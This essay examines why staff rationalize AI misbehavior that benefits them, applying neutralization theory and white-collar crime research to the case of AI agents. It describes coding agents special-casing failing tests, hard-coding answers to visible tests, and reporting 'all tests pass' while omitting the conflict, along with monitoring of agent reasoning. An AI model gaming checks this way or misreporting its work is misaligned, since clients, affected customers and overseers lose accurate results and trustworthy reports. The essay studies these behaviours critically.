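# Why staff rationalize going along with AI misbehavior that benefits them

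## What does it mean to go along with an AI's misbehavior?

Companies now give AI systems whole tasks, such as writing a program, following up sales leads or probing a network for weaknesses, and the systems sometimes break a rule, deceive someone or harm someone to finish them. AI misbehavior means any such action, whether or not a person asked for it. It can hurt the company that uses the system, but when it benefits the company, the people who work most closely with the system have a reason not to stop it. They go along with AI misbehavior when they know about or suspect it and then accept it, use its results, hide it or fail to report it.

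Developers are the people who design, train, test or release an AI system. Operators deploy it or run it to do an organization's work, and a large company may employ both. Most of them would presumably agree that cheating a customer is wrong, so their silence when an AI does it needs explaining. Criminologists and psychologists have long studied how people break norms they otherwise accept, and much of their explanation is that people rationalize. They find a reason why this particular case is acceptable, or why it is not their fault.

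### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a contractor is building a program that calculates refunds for a delivery company's late parcels. The client will pay once the program passes all 200 acceptance tests in the contract. The contractor's team uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes files and runs tests with little supervision. After a week, 199 tests pass, but the last one, about a parcel in transit on the night the clocks change, keeps failing. The agent then adds a few lines of code that check for that one parcel and return the refund required to pass the test. Every test now passes, so the client pays and the team collects a bonus that depended on the payment. Refunds for other parcels in transit on such a night will still be wrong.

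Programmers call this trick special-casing. It is a form of reward hacking, which means reaching a measured goal, such as a passed test, in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The client wanted correct refunds, and the tests were only a way to check for them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents on long tasks, defines reward hacking almost the same way, as getting the reward without accomplishing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogs the ways coding agents do this, including fitting code to the tests they can see.

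Real agents do much the same. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave AI models twenty small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, and the Chinese models Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 69% and 65%. Only 27% of the cheating attempts ended with a report that clearly explained the conflict. A report that all tests pass is narrowly true, as Ozer and Nti point out, but it misleads by omission.

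The delivery company's test, unlike theirs, is sound, and the fault is in the program. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a closer case. An agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. Instead, it wrote a program that recognized the public test inputs and returned stored answers. The program scored 97% on the tests the agent could see and 0% on the hidden ones.

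### Four positions

A person can go along with an agent's misbehavior in several ways, which differ in how much the person is to blame and what they can plausibly say afterwards.

The plainest way to take part in an AI's misbehavior is to tell the AI to do it. If the project lead tells the agent to special-case the failing test, the lead has used an AI to cheat the client. The lead isn't going along with the AI's misbehavior, because the wrong began with the lead.

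Staff can also invite misbehavior without asking for it, by setting a goal that rewards cheating. For example, a team lead might write "all two hundred tests green by Friday, whatever it takes" and leave the method open. Roberts and Zarrin (2026), in *From Values to Frameworks*, put a similar case to people who develop, market or sell AI agents. In it, a company tells a sales agent to make as many sales as possible, the human sellers earn their maximum bonuses, and the customer complains that the AI has found a way to "beat" the system.

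How much the inviter is to blame seems to depend on what they could foresee, and people can learn how wording affects an AI's behavior. Ozer and Nti reran their tasks with an added instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. Cheating stopped in all 280 attempts, across seven models. OpenAI also found that the wording of one of its prompts had encouraged an agent to misbehave. According to IT Brief UK, the company revised the prompt, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. Someone who knows that a prompt encourages misbehavior and leaves it unchanged has a weaker defense than someone writing such a prompt for the first time.

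The central case of going along with an AI's misbehavior is keeping the gain after finding out about it. An engineer on the team opens the file on Monday, after the client has paid, and realizes from the odd lines that the AI cheated. The engineer neither ordered nor foresaw the cheating, but now knows about it and has already received the bonus. Staying silent may begin as a single omission, but it rarely remains one, because the client will eventually ask why some refunds look wrong and somebody will have to answer.

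Staff can also go along with misbehavior by not looking into it. Suppose a lead notices that a test that had failed all week started passing overnight, and decides not to open the file. Psychologists call this willful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn a fact because knowing it would create a duty to act. Finding out can take very little effort. In the coding experiments in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), agents that had special-cased a test disclosed it every time someone asked for a final report. When nobody asked, two of the models did not disclose it in 52 of 52 cases. A lead who has no reason for suspicion has not gone along with anything. But outsiders cannot easily tell that lead from one who suspected something and looked away, which is part of why looking away is appealing.

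One person can move through several of these positions on a single contract. Suppose a project lead unknowingly invites an AI to cheat, then finds out and keeps the money. If the lead then writes "whatever it takes" on the next project, that comes close to instructing the AI to cheat.

### What developers and operators gain and see

Developers work toward release dates and test scores. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI replaced some of the evaluation figures in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, changing one coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%. Nothing about the change points to wrongdoing, but it suggests that a developer may think even a 0.2-point improvement is worth publishing. Special-casing can add far more than that where the tests are easy to game.

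Operators gain in more ordinary ways, such as a client's payment, a bonus, or lower costs because the agent did in a night what would have taken an engineer a week. The same act can benefit both sides, since a model that passes more tests sells better and lets the contractor bill sooner.

What each side can see is a different matter. Developers can often read a model's reasoning, the working text it produces before it acts, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text can catch far more misbehavior than watching actions and outputs alone. For its internal coding agents OpenAI runs an automated monitor over the messages, the reasoning, the commands and their results, but only the interactions that look problematic reach a human being, according to IT Brief UK. So a developer may hold the record of a wrong that no employee has read. The volume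 is large: when Anthropic checked its security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, it went through more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). (Anthropic found such cases and announced them itself, which is the opposite of going along.)

Operators tend to see less of an agent's reasoning than its developer does. Ozer and Nti, for example, got only summaries of it from GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. But operators know the job. The contractor's team can open the file and knows what the clock-change test was for, while the agent's developer may have a log that shows the trick clearly but not know that it concerns anyone's refund. Each side can assume that the other is keeping watch. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic, which said a test environment was left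 connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

### Excuses and justifications

If someone confronts the engineer about the special case, the engineer will owe an explanation, which sociologists call an account. *Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) divides accounts into excuses and justifications. A person who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it, as in "The agent wrote those lines and nobody told it to." A person who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong, as in "The contract asked for two hundred passing tests, and that is what we delivered."

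The excuse that the agent is to blame weakens once we know who set the target and who could have read the code. The justification that the code was fine weakens when we consider what the client was trying to buy and the customers who got wrong refunds. People often offer both at once, although they conflict, because if the code was fine, there is nothing to blame on the agent.

When an AI agent misbehaves and its team keeps quiet, there are also two things to explain, the misbehavior and the silence. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) describes "projected accounts", explanations that one person supplies for another's conduct. Its best examples come from game wardens in Virginia. One warden stopped a hunter who had not tagged his deer and told him, in a friendly way, that he had to remember to do it first thing. The hunter took up the suggestion that he had forgotten,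 and said he had not thought about the tag until he saw the warden.

Poulson and colleagues wrote about people, but staff do something similar when they explain an agent's conduct. "It was only doing what the tests rewarded" may explain what the agent did. It doesn't explain why the engineer kept quiet, though in conversation it can easily pass for an explanation of both. A project lead can also give the engineer an excuse, much as the warden did, by saying, "These agents do that all the time. You couldn't have known."

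Criminologists have sorted such reasons much more finely, into "neutralization techniques", but the simple division already fits what some AI developers say. For *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) interviewed 40 people who worked on predictive software for health care. The interviewers did not ask directly who was responsible for preventing harm, but the subject kept coming up. Some developers distanced themselves from possible harm, in eight ways. For example, some said that current medical practice was worse, some that a clinician made the real decision, and some that harm came from misuse of the product. Nichol and colleagues grouped the eight into statements that minimize the risk and statements that minimize the developer's responsibility, which is close to the division between justification and excuse. Other developers accepted responsibility, and the two groups barely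 overlapped.

Staff can more easily excuse themselves when an AI has both a vendor and an operator, because each side can blame the other. A software engineer told Roberts and Zarrin that responsibility lies with the people who use a tool and decide how to use it, and asked whether it would be OneNote's fault if someone planned a robbery in it. An operator can instead say that the vendor's agent did it. Staff at a large developer can also blame their colleagues. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) connects what developers say about their work with "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone to account for a product that many people made. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, the researcher Griffin, who interviewed more than 40 developers, says that society does not take developers seriously as moral actors, so they do not have to take themselves seriously either.

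### Rationalization, lies, mistakes and disagreement

Someone who defends the special case is rationalizing only if they accept a norm, have some awareness of having broken it, and give a reason that lets them keep both the gain and a decent opinion of themselves. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students defend using AI in their coursework, gives a clear example. One student admitted that their own use was "probably not very ethical", then distinguished between kinds of assignment in a way that made some of that use look better.

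A liar knows the truth and wants someone else to believe otherwise, as when the lead tells the client that the agent fixed the clock-change problem, knowing that it did not. A rationalizer mainly has to satisfy themselves, and may never say anything false. Rationalizing can lead to lying, though, because a silence the lead was comfortable with becomes a lie once the client asks a direct question.

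An honest mistake is also different. The engineer might take the added lines for a real repair, or blame the wrong refunds on an ordinary bug. Often it would be a bug. *SpecBench* examined programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the parts of a program worked separately but failed in combination. Such a mistake should end when somebody points to the lines and explains them.

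Or the engineer might have reasons to think that no wrong took place, for instance because the test itself is faulty. Tests sometimes are, and *The Verification Horizon* warns that some changes affecting which tests run are legitimate compatibility fixes. An engineer who thinks this can tell the client. Kimi K3, another Chinese model that Ozer and Nti tried, rewrote its solution to pass the contradictory test in 83 of 120 attempts, but in 70 of those its output included a clear explanation of the conflict and a request for a corrected test. An engineer goes along with the misbehavior by deleting such a note before delivery instead of forwarding it to the client.

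It helps to ask whether the person would give the client the same reason, and whether they would accept that reason if the bonus depended on the test failing. Neither question settles a case, and sincerity proves little because people come to believe their own reasons.

### How little research has observed AI staff

Few studies look at AI staff directly, and most of those rely on asking them questions. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, which is based on 40 interviews, notes that public and academic debate has paid little attention to developers as people who make ethical choices. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that, in medical AI, far less is known about developers than about clinicians, patients and health system leaders.

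The interviews have limits. Nichol and colleagues finished theirs in July 2020, well before today's coding agents, and they explicitly do not claim that any mental mechanism was suppressing the developers' consciences. Roberts and Zarrin interviewed eleven people for half an hour each about hypothetical cases. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It reports that repeated conflicts between principle and productivity lead AI professionals to disengagement, resignation or rationalization, but it relies on their own accounts of their work. None of these studies presented staff with profitable AI misbehavior and recorded what they did.

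Most predictions about the contractor's team are therefore inferences from other settings, mainly white-collar crime, laboratory experiments with volunteers, and older cases of software that cheated or did harm. The wrongdoers in those settings were mostly people. Reporting an AI agent ought to be easier, because it doesn't betray a colleague or ruin anyone's career, except perhaps the reporter's own. But staff can also easily blame the agent, which could make it easier to go along with the misbehavior.

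## What excuses do white-collar offenders give, and how would they sound about an AI?

Research on these excuses began with juvenile delinquents. In the 1950s many criminologists believed that delinquents lived by an inverted moral code in which stealing was right. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, doubted this because many delinquents seemed ashamed when caught and often admired honest people. They also drew sharp lines about whom one could rob, which would make little sense if they saw nothing wrong with robbery. Sykes and Matza cautioned that much of the evidence for shame came from clinicians' impressions.

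Sykes and Matza concluded that most delinquents accept the norms they break and get around them by finding exceptions. Some exceptions are widely accepted. A soldier may kill in battle, and a court will acquit someone who acted in self-defense. Delinquents extend such defenses to cases that no court would accept. Sykes and Matza called these justifications "techniques of neutralization" because they let people break a norm without seeing themselves as wrongdoers. They believed that the techniques come before the offense and make it possible, but later researchers have found that claim hard to test.

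They described five techniques. In a denial of responsibility, offenders believe that forces outside their control, such as bad companions or a slum neighborhood, pushed them into the act. In a denial of injury, they tell themselves that nobody was really hurt, for example because they only "borrowed" a stolen car or because the owner of a smashed window could afford a new one.

Offenders who deny the victim usually claim that the victim deserved it, as when a thief steals from a store owner he thinks is crooked. Sykes and Matza also described another form, in which the victim is absent, unknown or so abstract that the offender hardly thinks of anyone. Offenders who condemn their condemners change the subject to the faults of the police, teachers or whoever is accusing them. Those who appeal to higher loyalties put their friends or gang ahead of the law, although they still believe in the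 law. In Scott and Lyman's terms, denial of responsibility is an excuse and the other four techniques are justifications.

### Embezzlers, price-fixers and tax cheats

Kieffer and Sloan (2009), in *Overcoming Moral Hurdles*, argue that the same five categories fit white-collar offenders, people who commit crimes such as fraud or price-fixing in the course of respectable work. The research on embezzlers is older than these categories. Cressey (1952), in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, reported interviews with about 125 men in prisons in Illinois, California and Indiana. All had accepted a position of trust in good faith and then abused it, mostly by taking money.

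Cressey concluded that an embezzler needs two things, the skill to take the money and a way of describing the act that makes it acceptable. The skill was ordinary, and one accountant said he had learned it in school, in courses on detecting embezzlement. The description, which Cressey called a verbalization, let a man keep thinking of himself as trustworthy while he used money that wasn't his. Cressey's main example is "borrowing". Men who had borrowed for a long time, and who believed they had never gone beyond their own resources, did not consider themselves criminals in any sense.

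Cressey also asked the men, in at least four ways, where they had got the idea. In at least 80% of cases neither he nor they could name a particular source. They had absorbed it from general notions about business, such as that cheating a large, impersonal corporation isn't quite criminal.

Cressey relied on prisoners' recollections, so his findings needed repeating. In *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, Klenowski and Copes (2013) repeated the work with 25 men in federal prisons and found strong support for the importance of verbalizations. They found little support for another of Cressey's conditions, that the offender has a problem he feels unable to share with anyone. About half of the men never mentioned one. If they are right, a bonus and a suitable excuse might be enough for the contractor's team to go along with the faked refund test, even if no one on the team has secret debts.

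In *Denying the guilty mind*, Benson (1985) interviewed 30 convicted white-collar offenders and found that their excuses depended on what they had done. Most agreed that their conduct probably fell under the statute but denied having a guilty mind. A federal prosecutor told Benson that intent matters so much because the two sides would still argue about it even if they had a film of the events and agreed about who had handled which piece of paper.

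Four of the offenders worked in the building trade and were convicted in the same antitrust case. When they did not want to win a bid, they had asked competitors what price to submit. They called this a "technical violation" and said it was "a way of doing business before we even got into the business". Benson compares them to a basketball player who fouls an opponent on purpose. The player breaks a rule in order to win, and players are supposed to try to win. Similarly, a contractor who breaks antitrust law to stay in business can feel that he is doing exactly what businesspeople are supposed to do.

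The six tax offenders blamed ignorance and bad record-keeping, or said that everybody cheats. One said he had taken the untaxed cash mainly for his employees. The four who had stolen from a bank or a union fund said plainly that they had known it was wrong. Because embezzlement can't be accidental, they could only explain why they had acted out of character. One described an unhappy marriage and debts he had run up to impress his wife.

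The ten people convicted of fraud or false statements were the most defiant. Seven claimed to be innocent, although each admitted that a fraud had taken place. They typically said their associates had set them up. Benson's explanation is that fraud means deliberately misleading someone, which is hard to imagine doing by accident or for the victim's own good, so a person who will not confess to it has to blame someone else.

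Benson's general point that the way an offense is committed limits the excuses an offender can give seems plausible, but his groups are tiny. Aberg (2019) studied how suspects in Swedish accounting and tax cases answered accusations during questioning, and found no difference between the two groups in which techniques they used. This is only weak evidence against Benson, because tax returns and company accounts are both paperwork that someone could plausibly get wrong, so his theory would predict similar excuses for them.

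A bigger difficulty is that offenders choose their words to suit the listener. *Sad Tales* (1982) looked at what white-collar defendants told federal probation officers. It treats their accounts as self-presentation and assesses them by how well they matched what judges prefer to hear. Stories told after a conviction may reveal more about what the offender hopes will work than about what he told himself when he committed the crime.

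There is also little reason to think that white-collar offenders are especially good at making excuses. Benson once thought they differed from other criminals. In TSPR's *White Collar Criminals Deny Guilt* (2005), he says they almost always explain at length why no crime took place, whereas many street criminals admit the crime and try to justify it. But *Revisiting the Guilty Mind* (Stadler and Benson, 2012) directly compared white-collar and street criminals in federal prison and found that they may not think differently. AI staff are probably not unusually good at rationalizing either, so it makes more sense to look at which excuses their situation allows.

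### Longer lists

Later researchers added many techniques to the original five, and three of the additions seem especially likely at work. One is to plead necessity, which means saying that there was no acceptable alternative. Another is to say that "everyone does it", appealing to what is normal in the trade, as Benson's contractors did. The third is the moral ledger, which the criminologist Carl Klockars described in a book about a dealer in stolen goods. People who use it weigh their good deeds against their bad ones and think that enough good makes up for the occasional wrong.

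How often offenders use each excuse varies a good deal between studies. *Neutralising White-Collar Crime* (Simončič, Jager and Plesničar, 2024) analyzed what a group of Slovenian managers told the media about their trials for economic crimes. The managers mostly denied responsibility, appealed to loyalty and economic necessity, and attacked their accusers. They denied harm much less often, and they never denied the victim or used the "ledger" excuse that their good deeds outweighed the bad. *Accounting for Identity Theft* (Copes, Vieraitis and colleagues, 2013) studied 49 convicted identity thieves and found that denying harm was their most common excuse. The managers were defending themselves in public and the thieves were talking to researchers, which may explain part of the difference.

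Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, tried to put all of this in order. They collected 1,251 different excuses from published work and sorted them into four groups, containing 12 techniques and 60 subtechniques. The groups follow from a simple piece of logic. To escape blame, people can deny that they did anything wrong or deny that they were responsible for it, and there are two ways of doing each:

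- **Distorting the facts** means changing the story so that no norm applies. Denial of injury belongs here.
- **Negating the norm** means admitting the facts but playing down the rule. Attacks on accusers, higher loyalties, "everyone does it" and the ledger all belong here.
- **Blaming the circumstances** means admitting the wrong but pointing to something outside oneself, such as a boss, a deadline or a tool. Necessity belongs here, and so do most denials of responsibility.
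- **Hiding behind oneself** means blaming one's own ignorance, weakness or character.

With each group of excuses, the speaker concedes more than with the one before. Someone who says "nothing happened" can still fall back on "the rule is silly" and then on "my boss made me", but it is hard to go back. Kaptein and van Helvoort do not claim that people work through the list in order, and they suggest testing this. They asked nine academics and practitioners to sort 30 of the excuses, and the results matched their own classification by technique in 93% of cases and by subtechnique in 85%. That is good agreement, but the sample was small and came from the same collection they had used to build the model.

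The psychologist Albert Bandura made a similar list. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the mental steps that keep people from blaming themselves for harmful conduct, and he described eight of them. Two are ways to deny responsibility, by displacing it onto someone in authority or diffusing it through a group. Distorting the consequences is close to denial of injury, and so is euphemistic labeling, since "borrowing" makes the injury sound smaller. Dehumanizing the victims and blaming them are both ways to deny that there is a proper victim. Moral justification, the claim that the harm serves a worthy purpose, resembles the appeal to higher loyalties.

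In advantageous comparison, Bandura's remaining mechanism, people compare the act with something worse. It is not among the original five neutralization techniques, but Benson's offenders used it when they contrasted themselves with bank robbers. Condemning the condemners and the moral ledger have no obvious counterpart among Bandura's eight mechanisms. The two traditions otherwise overlap so much that findings about moral disengagement are usually relevant to neutralization too, and Kaptein and van Helvoort include most of Bandura's mechanisms in their model.

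### The same excuses about a coding agent

The table pairs excuses people have given with versions the contractor's team might use about the faked refund test. The versions in the right-hand column are invented.

| Technique | Documented version | Constructed version about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | A tax offender told Benson that his records were "one big mess". | "The model did it. Nobody told it to." |
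| Denial of injury | Embezzlers said they "only borrowed the money", a phrase that Kaptein and van Helvoort take from Cressey's 1953 book. | "It was only a test." |
| Denial of the victim | "You get what you pay for" comes from a study of veterinarians that Kaptein and van Helvoort cite. | "If they wanted it to work every night of the year, they should have paid for more tests." |
| Condemning the condemners | Antitrust offenders told Benson that prosecutors only wanted to advance their careers. | "Their own engineers ship code they've never read." |
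| Appeal to higher loyalties | A tax offender told Benson that he gave employees cash "because of my feeling for them". | "The juniors on this team were counting on that bonus." |
| Necessity | An antitrust offender told Benson that it was "a method of survival". | "One more week and we'd have lost the contract." |
| "Everyone does it" | "Everybody cheats on their income tax", a tax offender told Benson. | "All these agents special-case tests, and everybody ships the result." |
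| Moral ledger | A car thief "felt like the world owed me something", in a study that Kaptein and van Helvoort cite. | "We fixed a dozen bugs for them that weren't in the contract." |
| Advantageous comparison | An embezzler told Benson that he "could have pulled this off on a grander scale". | "It faked one test. It could have faked them all." |

"The model did it" is a new version of an old excuse. Kaptein and van Helvoort's collection includes "The computer is to blame" and a soldier's claim that his gun or grenade did the killing. A person throws the grenade, and a person wrote the instructions that lead an ordinary program to miscalculate a refund, but the agent produced the special case without anyone on the team suggesting it. The excuse is therefore partly true, which should make it more convincing to the client and to the team itself.

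In Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme, however, blaming a tool belongs with the excuses that admit a wrong took place. A team that says "the model did it" has more or less agreed that the special case was cheating, and the client can then ask what the team did once it knew.

AI probably strengthens the excuse "Nobody told it to" more than any other. Benson's offenders had to argue about their own intent, which prosecutors could infer from what they did. In the refund case, the only visible act that night was software writing a few lines while the team slept. If Benson is right that the mechanics of an offense limit the excuses for it, AI greatly changes which excuses are available. His fraud offenders had few options because people do not mislead others by accident. With an agent, a company can mislead its client and profit from it before any person intends to deceive anyone. Staff who benefit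 from something very like fraud can then make the same kind of excuse as the tax offender with the messy records.

This is an inference from interviews with 30 people about crimes that didn't involve AI. It also applies only until the engineer finds the added lines, because the excuse doesn't justify staying silent after that.

An agent also makes a convenient scapegoat because it has no reputation to defend, whereas the associates whom Benson's fraud offenders blamed could hire lawyers and give their own version of events. But the agent may reveal what happened, as Ghosh's agents did when asked for a final report, so a team's attempt to blame it could fail if someone asks when it first reported the trick.

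"It was only a test" sounds reasonable because faking a test hurts nobody directly. The harm comes later, to the delivery company's customers. They are scattered strangers who may never notice it, the kind of victim Sykes and Matza thought offenders easily forget. A human programmer who faked the test could give the same excuse, but staff who work with AI agents will have many occasions to use it, because reward hacking very often consists of beating a test.

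Pleading ignorance also becomes easier with an AI. Kaptein and van Helvoort's fourth group of excuses includes "I did not know the weapon was loaded". Staff can say something similar about an agent whose behavior they can't fully predict, and the first time it may well be true. But after an agent has special-cased a test on one project, the same people can hardly be surprised if it happens on the next.

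A team can now say "everyone does it" about AI agents as well as about other companies. This strengthens the excuse less than it seems to, because the claim about agents is easy to check and is false for some of them, such as the two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

The other excuses would sound much the same about an AI. Necessity, loyalty, the ledger and attacks on the client are all reasons for keeping the money, and the deadline, the bonus and the difficult client would be the same if a person had written the lines. Loyalty may be a little weaker as an excuse. Sykes and Matza's delinquents said that one must never squeal on a friend, but an agent is not a friend in that sense, so the engineer would have to appeal to loyalty to colleagues who might lose a bonus or a job.

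### What companies say

When an AI's misbehavior becomes public, the company that built or used it will also have to explain itself. An individual's excuse only works if that person at least partly believes it, but several people usually write a company's statement, and it can work even if none of them believes it.

*From “We Didn’t Do It” to “We’ve Learned Our Lesson”* (Schoultz and Flyghed, 2019) examines how three companies with Swedish roots responded to accusations. Critics accused Lundin Petroleum of taking part in crimes against humanity in Sudan, Stora Enso of land grabbing in Brazil and China, and Telia of bribery and of helping repressive governments in Central Asia with surveillance. Schoultz and Flyghed listed 25 kinds of denial, drawing on more than 300 company publications, more than 500 news items and earlier research.

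Many of these excuses resemble those Sykes and Matza described. Telia pleaded necessity, saying it had to follow Uzbek law, which gave the police access to data on its network. Lundin Petroleum condemned its condemners and used euphemisms, calling prosecutors' interrogations of its people "dialogs" or "interviews".

Other denials are hard for an individual to use. A company can decline to comment because an investigation is under way, or associate itself with a respected human rights organization. It can also spread responsibility across its board, lawyers and managers so that nobody seems to have made the decision, or blame everything on a few people who have left. Telia accepted responsibility for bribery in Uzbekistan as part of a $965 million settlement, while blaming former managers and describing itself as a changed company. A Swedish district court acquitted the former chief executive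 and two other senior officials of bribery in 2019, and the prosecutor appealed.

Companies also have more reason than individuals to avoid a plain apology, because admitting guilt invites lawsuits. They often express sympathy instead, but they can also offer a technical explanation. Toyota, for example, pointed to sticky gas pedals after fatal accidents, a case Schoultz and Flyghed take from an earlier study of the car industry. An AI company could easily attribute a deception to a flaw in training. That explanation might be accurate but still leave out who knew about the flaw and when.

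Schoultz and Flyghed argue that once the public accepts an excuse from one company, other companies can use it. Employees could presumably use it too. Most of Cressey's embezzlers could not say where they had learned to call their theft borrowing. Similarly, an engineer who says that the model "behaved unexpectedly" may have taken the phrase from a vendor's statement about someone else's incident.

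## Do the excuses cause wrongdoing or only follow it?

Excuses can help predict who will go along with an AI's misbehavior only if people have them in mind before they decide. The embezzlers in Cressey's study and the price-fixers in Benson's gave their excuses after they had been convicted. If an embezzler first told himself in prison that he had only borrowed the money, that excuse can't be why he stole it, though it may explain how he lives with the theft.

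According to Kaptein and van Helvoort, Sykes and Matza chose "neutralization" for a justification that comes before the act and "rationalization" for one that comes after it. Writers increasingly use the two words interchangeably, but whether the excuses come before or after the act remains an open question. Kaptein and van Helvoort report that the criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes consider this question the theory's most significant obstacle.

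Maruna and Copes reviewed five decades of research in 2005 and found only mixed support for neutralization theory. They thought this was partly because researchers had used it to explain why people start offending. That use made little sense to them, because they could not see how anyone could neutralize an act before committing it, and it made the theory hard to test. They preferred to use the theory to explain why offenders continue or stop. They also rejected the common view that every excuse is bad and that offenders must accept complete responsibility to reform.

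Nobody records what embezzlers think before they steal, so it is hard to tell whether their excuses came first. But people do seem to excuse things in advance. For example, a dieter can decide on the way to a birthday party that the diet doesn't apply there.

When an AI commits the first wrong, an excuse can also come after the AI's act but before the employee's own. By the time the engineer opens the refund program on Monday, the agent has already faked the test, but the engineer has not yet decided whether to tell the client. If the engineer excuses the faked test before deciding, that excuse could help cause the engineer's silence.

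### Following the same people over time

Researchers can test which comes first by asking people what excuses they accept and later asking what they have done. In *Techniques of Neutralization: A Reconceptualization and Empirical Examination*, Minor (1981) surveyed 478 students twice about minor misconduct, including marijuana use, fighting, being drunk and disorderly, and sex outside marriage. For the most part, students who accepted excuses for a behavior were more likely to say in the second survey that they had done it.

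This link was stronger among students who had committed the offense before than among those who hadn't. Minor had expected the opposite, because students who had never done it would have the most guilt to overcome. The result fits Maruna and Copes's view that excuses mainly help people continue wrongdoing they have already started. It might also mean that an excuse has no effect on someone who isn't tempted, since many of the students who had never smoked marijuana may not have wanted to. The contractor's team already faces temptation, because the agent has earned them the bonus.

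*Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency* (Topalli, Higgins and Copes, 2014) used data from a gang-prevention program to follow young people from age 12 to 16. They fell into four stable groups, and those who accepted more excuses also offended more, year after year. A statistical model of the same data suggested that accepting excuses caused delinquency.

Such stable groups also suggest a third possibility, that some people are more inclined both to make excuses and to offend. Topalli and colleagues argue for treating the readiness to neutralize as a lasting difference between individuals. Their model is better evidence of cause than a prison interview, but it can't rule out unmeasured causes.

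### What employees say they would do

Research on employees is closer to the refund case, though much of it relies on imagined situations. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) studied why employees break their companies' computer security rules. In one scenario, a middle manager named Pekka wants to work while traveling. He copies a database of customers' credit card numbers to an unencrypted USB drive, although his company forbids this and has recently reprimanded someone for it. Respondents estimated the chance that they would do the same and rated how far they agreed with excuses such as that breaking the policy is all right if it gets a job done.

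Respondents who agreed with the excuses rated themselves as more likely to break the rule. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation with intention to break it was 0.66 for the appeal to higher loyalties (in this survey, getting one's work done), 0.57 for necessity, 0.55 for the moral ledger, 0.53 for denial of injury, 0.45 for condemning the condemners and 0.34 for denial of responsibility. The prospect of punishment was more weakly correlated with intention, at −0.28 for formal sanctions and −0.30 for informal ones, such as losing colleagues' respect.

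Vance's (2010) dissertation, *Why do employees violate is security policies?*, tested neutralization theory and two other theories. Across three studies, Vance surveyed a total of 1,423 professionals in seven organizations across 47 countries.

These numbers are still weak evidence that excuses cause wrongdoing. Respondents read a story and answered a single question about what they would do, which people may not know or admit. The questions also overlap. Someone who agrees that it is all right to break the policy to get a job done has nearly said that they would copy the database.

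A survey taken at one time also can't show whether the excuse or the habit came first. An employee who already carries customer data around on a USB drive has a reason to agree with the excuses. Siponen and Vance ran several checks on whether asking everything in one questionnaire had distorted the results and concluded that this was not a problem, but those checks don't show which came first.

The violations were also minor. In *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021) examined whether excuses still matter when getting caught could end a career. They asked future auditors about altering their working papers to hide irregularities, which could cost an auditor the license to practice. The threat of sanctions made the future auditors less willing to do it, but some might still deny responsibility, for example by saying that a supervisor had pressured them.

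That was the weakest excuse in Siponen and Vance's survey, probably in part because the questions were about not knowing or understanding the policy. Blaming a boss is a different kind of denial, and blaming an AI agent is a third kind, which neither survey asked about.

Unlike some other research on security rules, a Finnish dissertation that Siponen supervised (Vestman, 2020) concluded that employees do not necessarily use the theory's techniques to justify their violations.

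A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can at least show whether a pattern holds up. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that employees who were more morally disengaged at work committed more misconduct, even after allowing for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. These employees were also less helpful to colleagues and employers. *Do ethics matter?* (2026), another meta-analysis, puts the correlation between moral disengagement and that kind of helpfulness at a moderate −0.34.

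Ogunfowora and colleagues also looked at how disengagement might lead to misconduct. Disengaged employees were less likely to notice a moral question, judged the act less harshly and expected to feel less guilt. This is what we would expect if the excuses have their effect before the misconduct. Afterward, however, disengaged employees reported more guilt and shame than others. The excuses may therefore do more to make misconduct easier than to relieve guilt about it later, although this evidence is also correlational.

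Ogunfowora and colleagues report that disengagement was linked to misconduct about as strongly when researchers measured it as a reaction to one situation as when they measured it as a lasting trait. So a team of ordinary people may go along with an agent's cheating if the situation gives them an excuse. Using mild words for bad acts was more strongly linked to misconduct than offering lofty justifications or spreading the blame, but few studies had compared these excuses. Calling a faked test "special-casing" is arguably an example of such mild wording.

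### An experiment with dice

Experiments can provide much better evidence of cause than surveys, because the researcher, rather than the respondent, determines who has an excuse and can compare how people behave with and without it. Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) did this in *Justified ethicality*, using a die under a cup. Participants rolled it in private, looked at the result through a hole in the cup, and reported the number. Higher numbers paid more, and nobody could tell who had lied.

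Some participants rolled a die once. Others rolled it three times, supposedly to check that it was fair, but were told that only the first roll counted. The extra rolls let people see a higher number that could have come up first, but didn't change the pay or the chance of getting caught.

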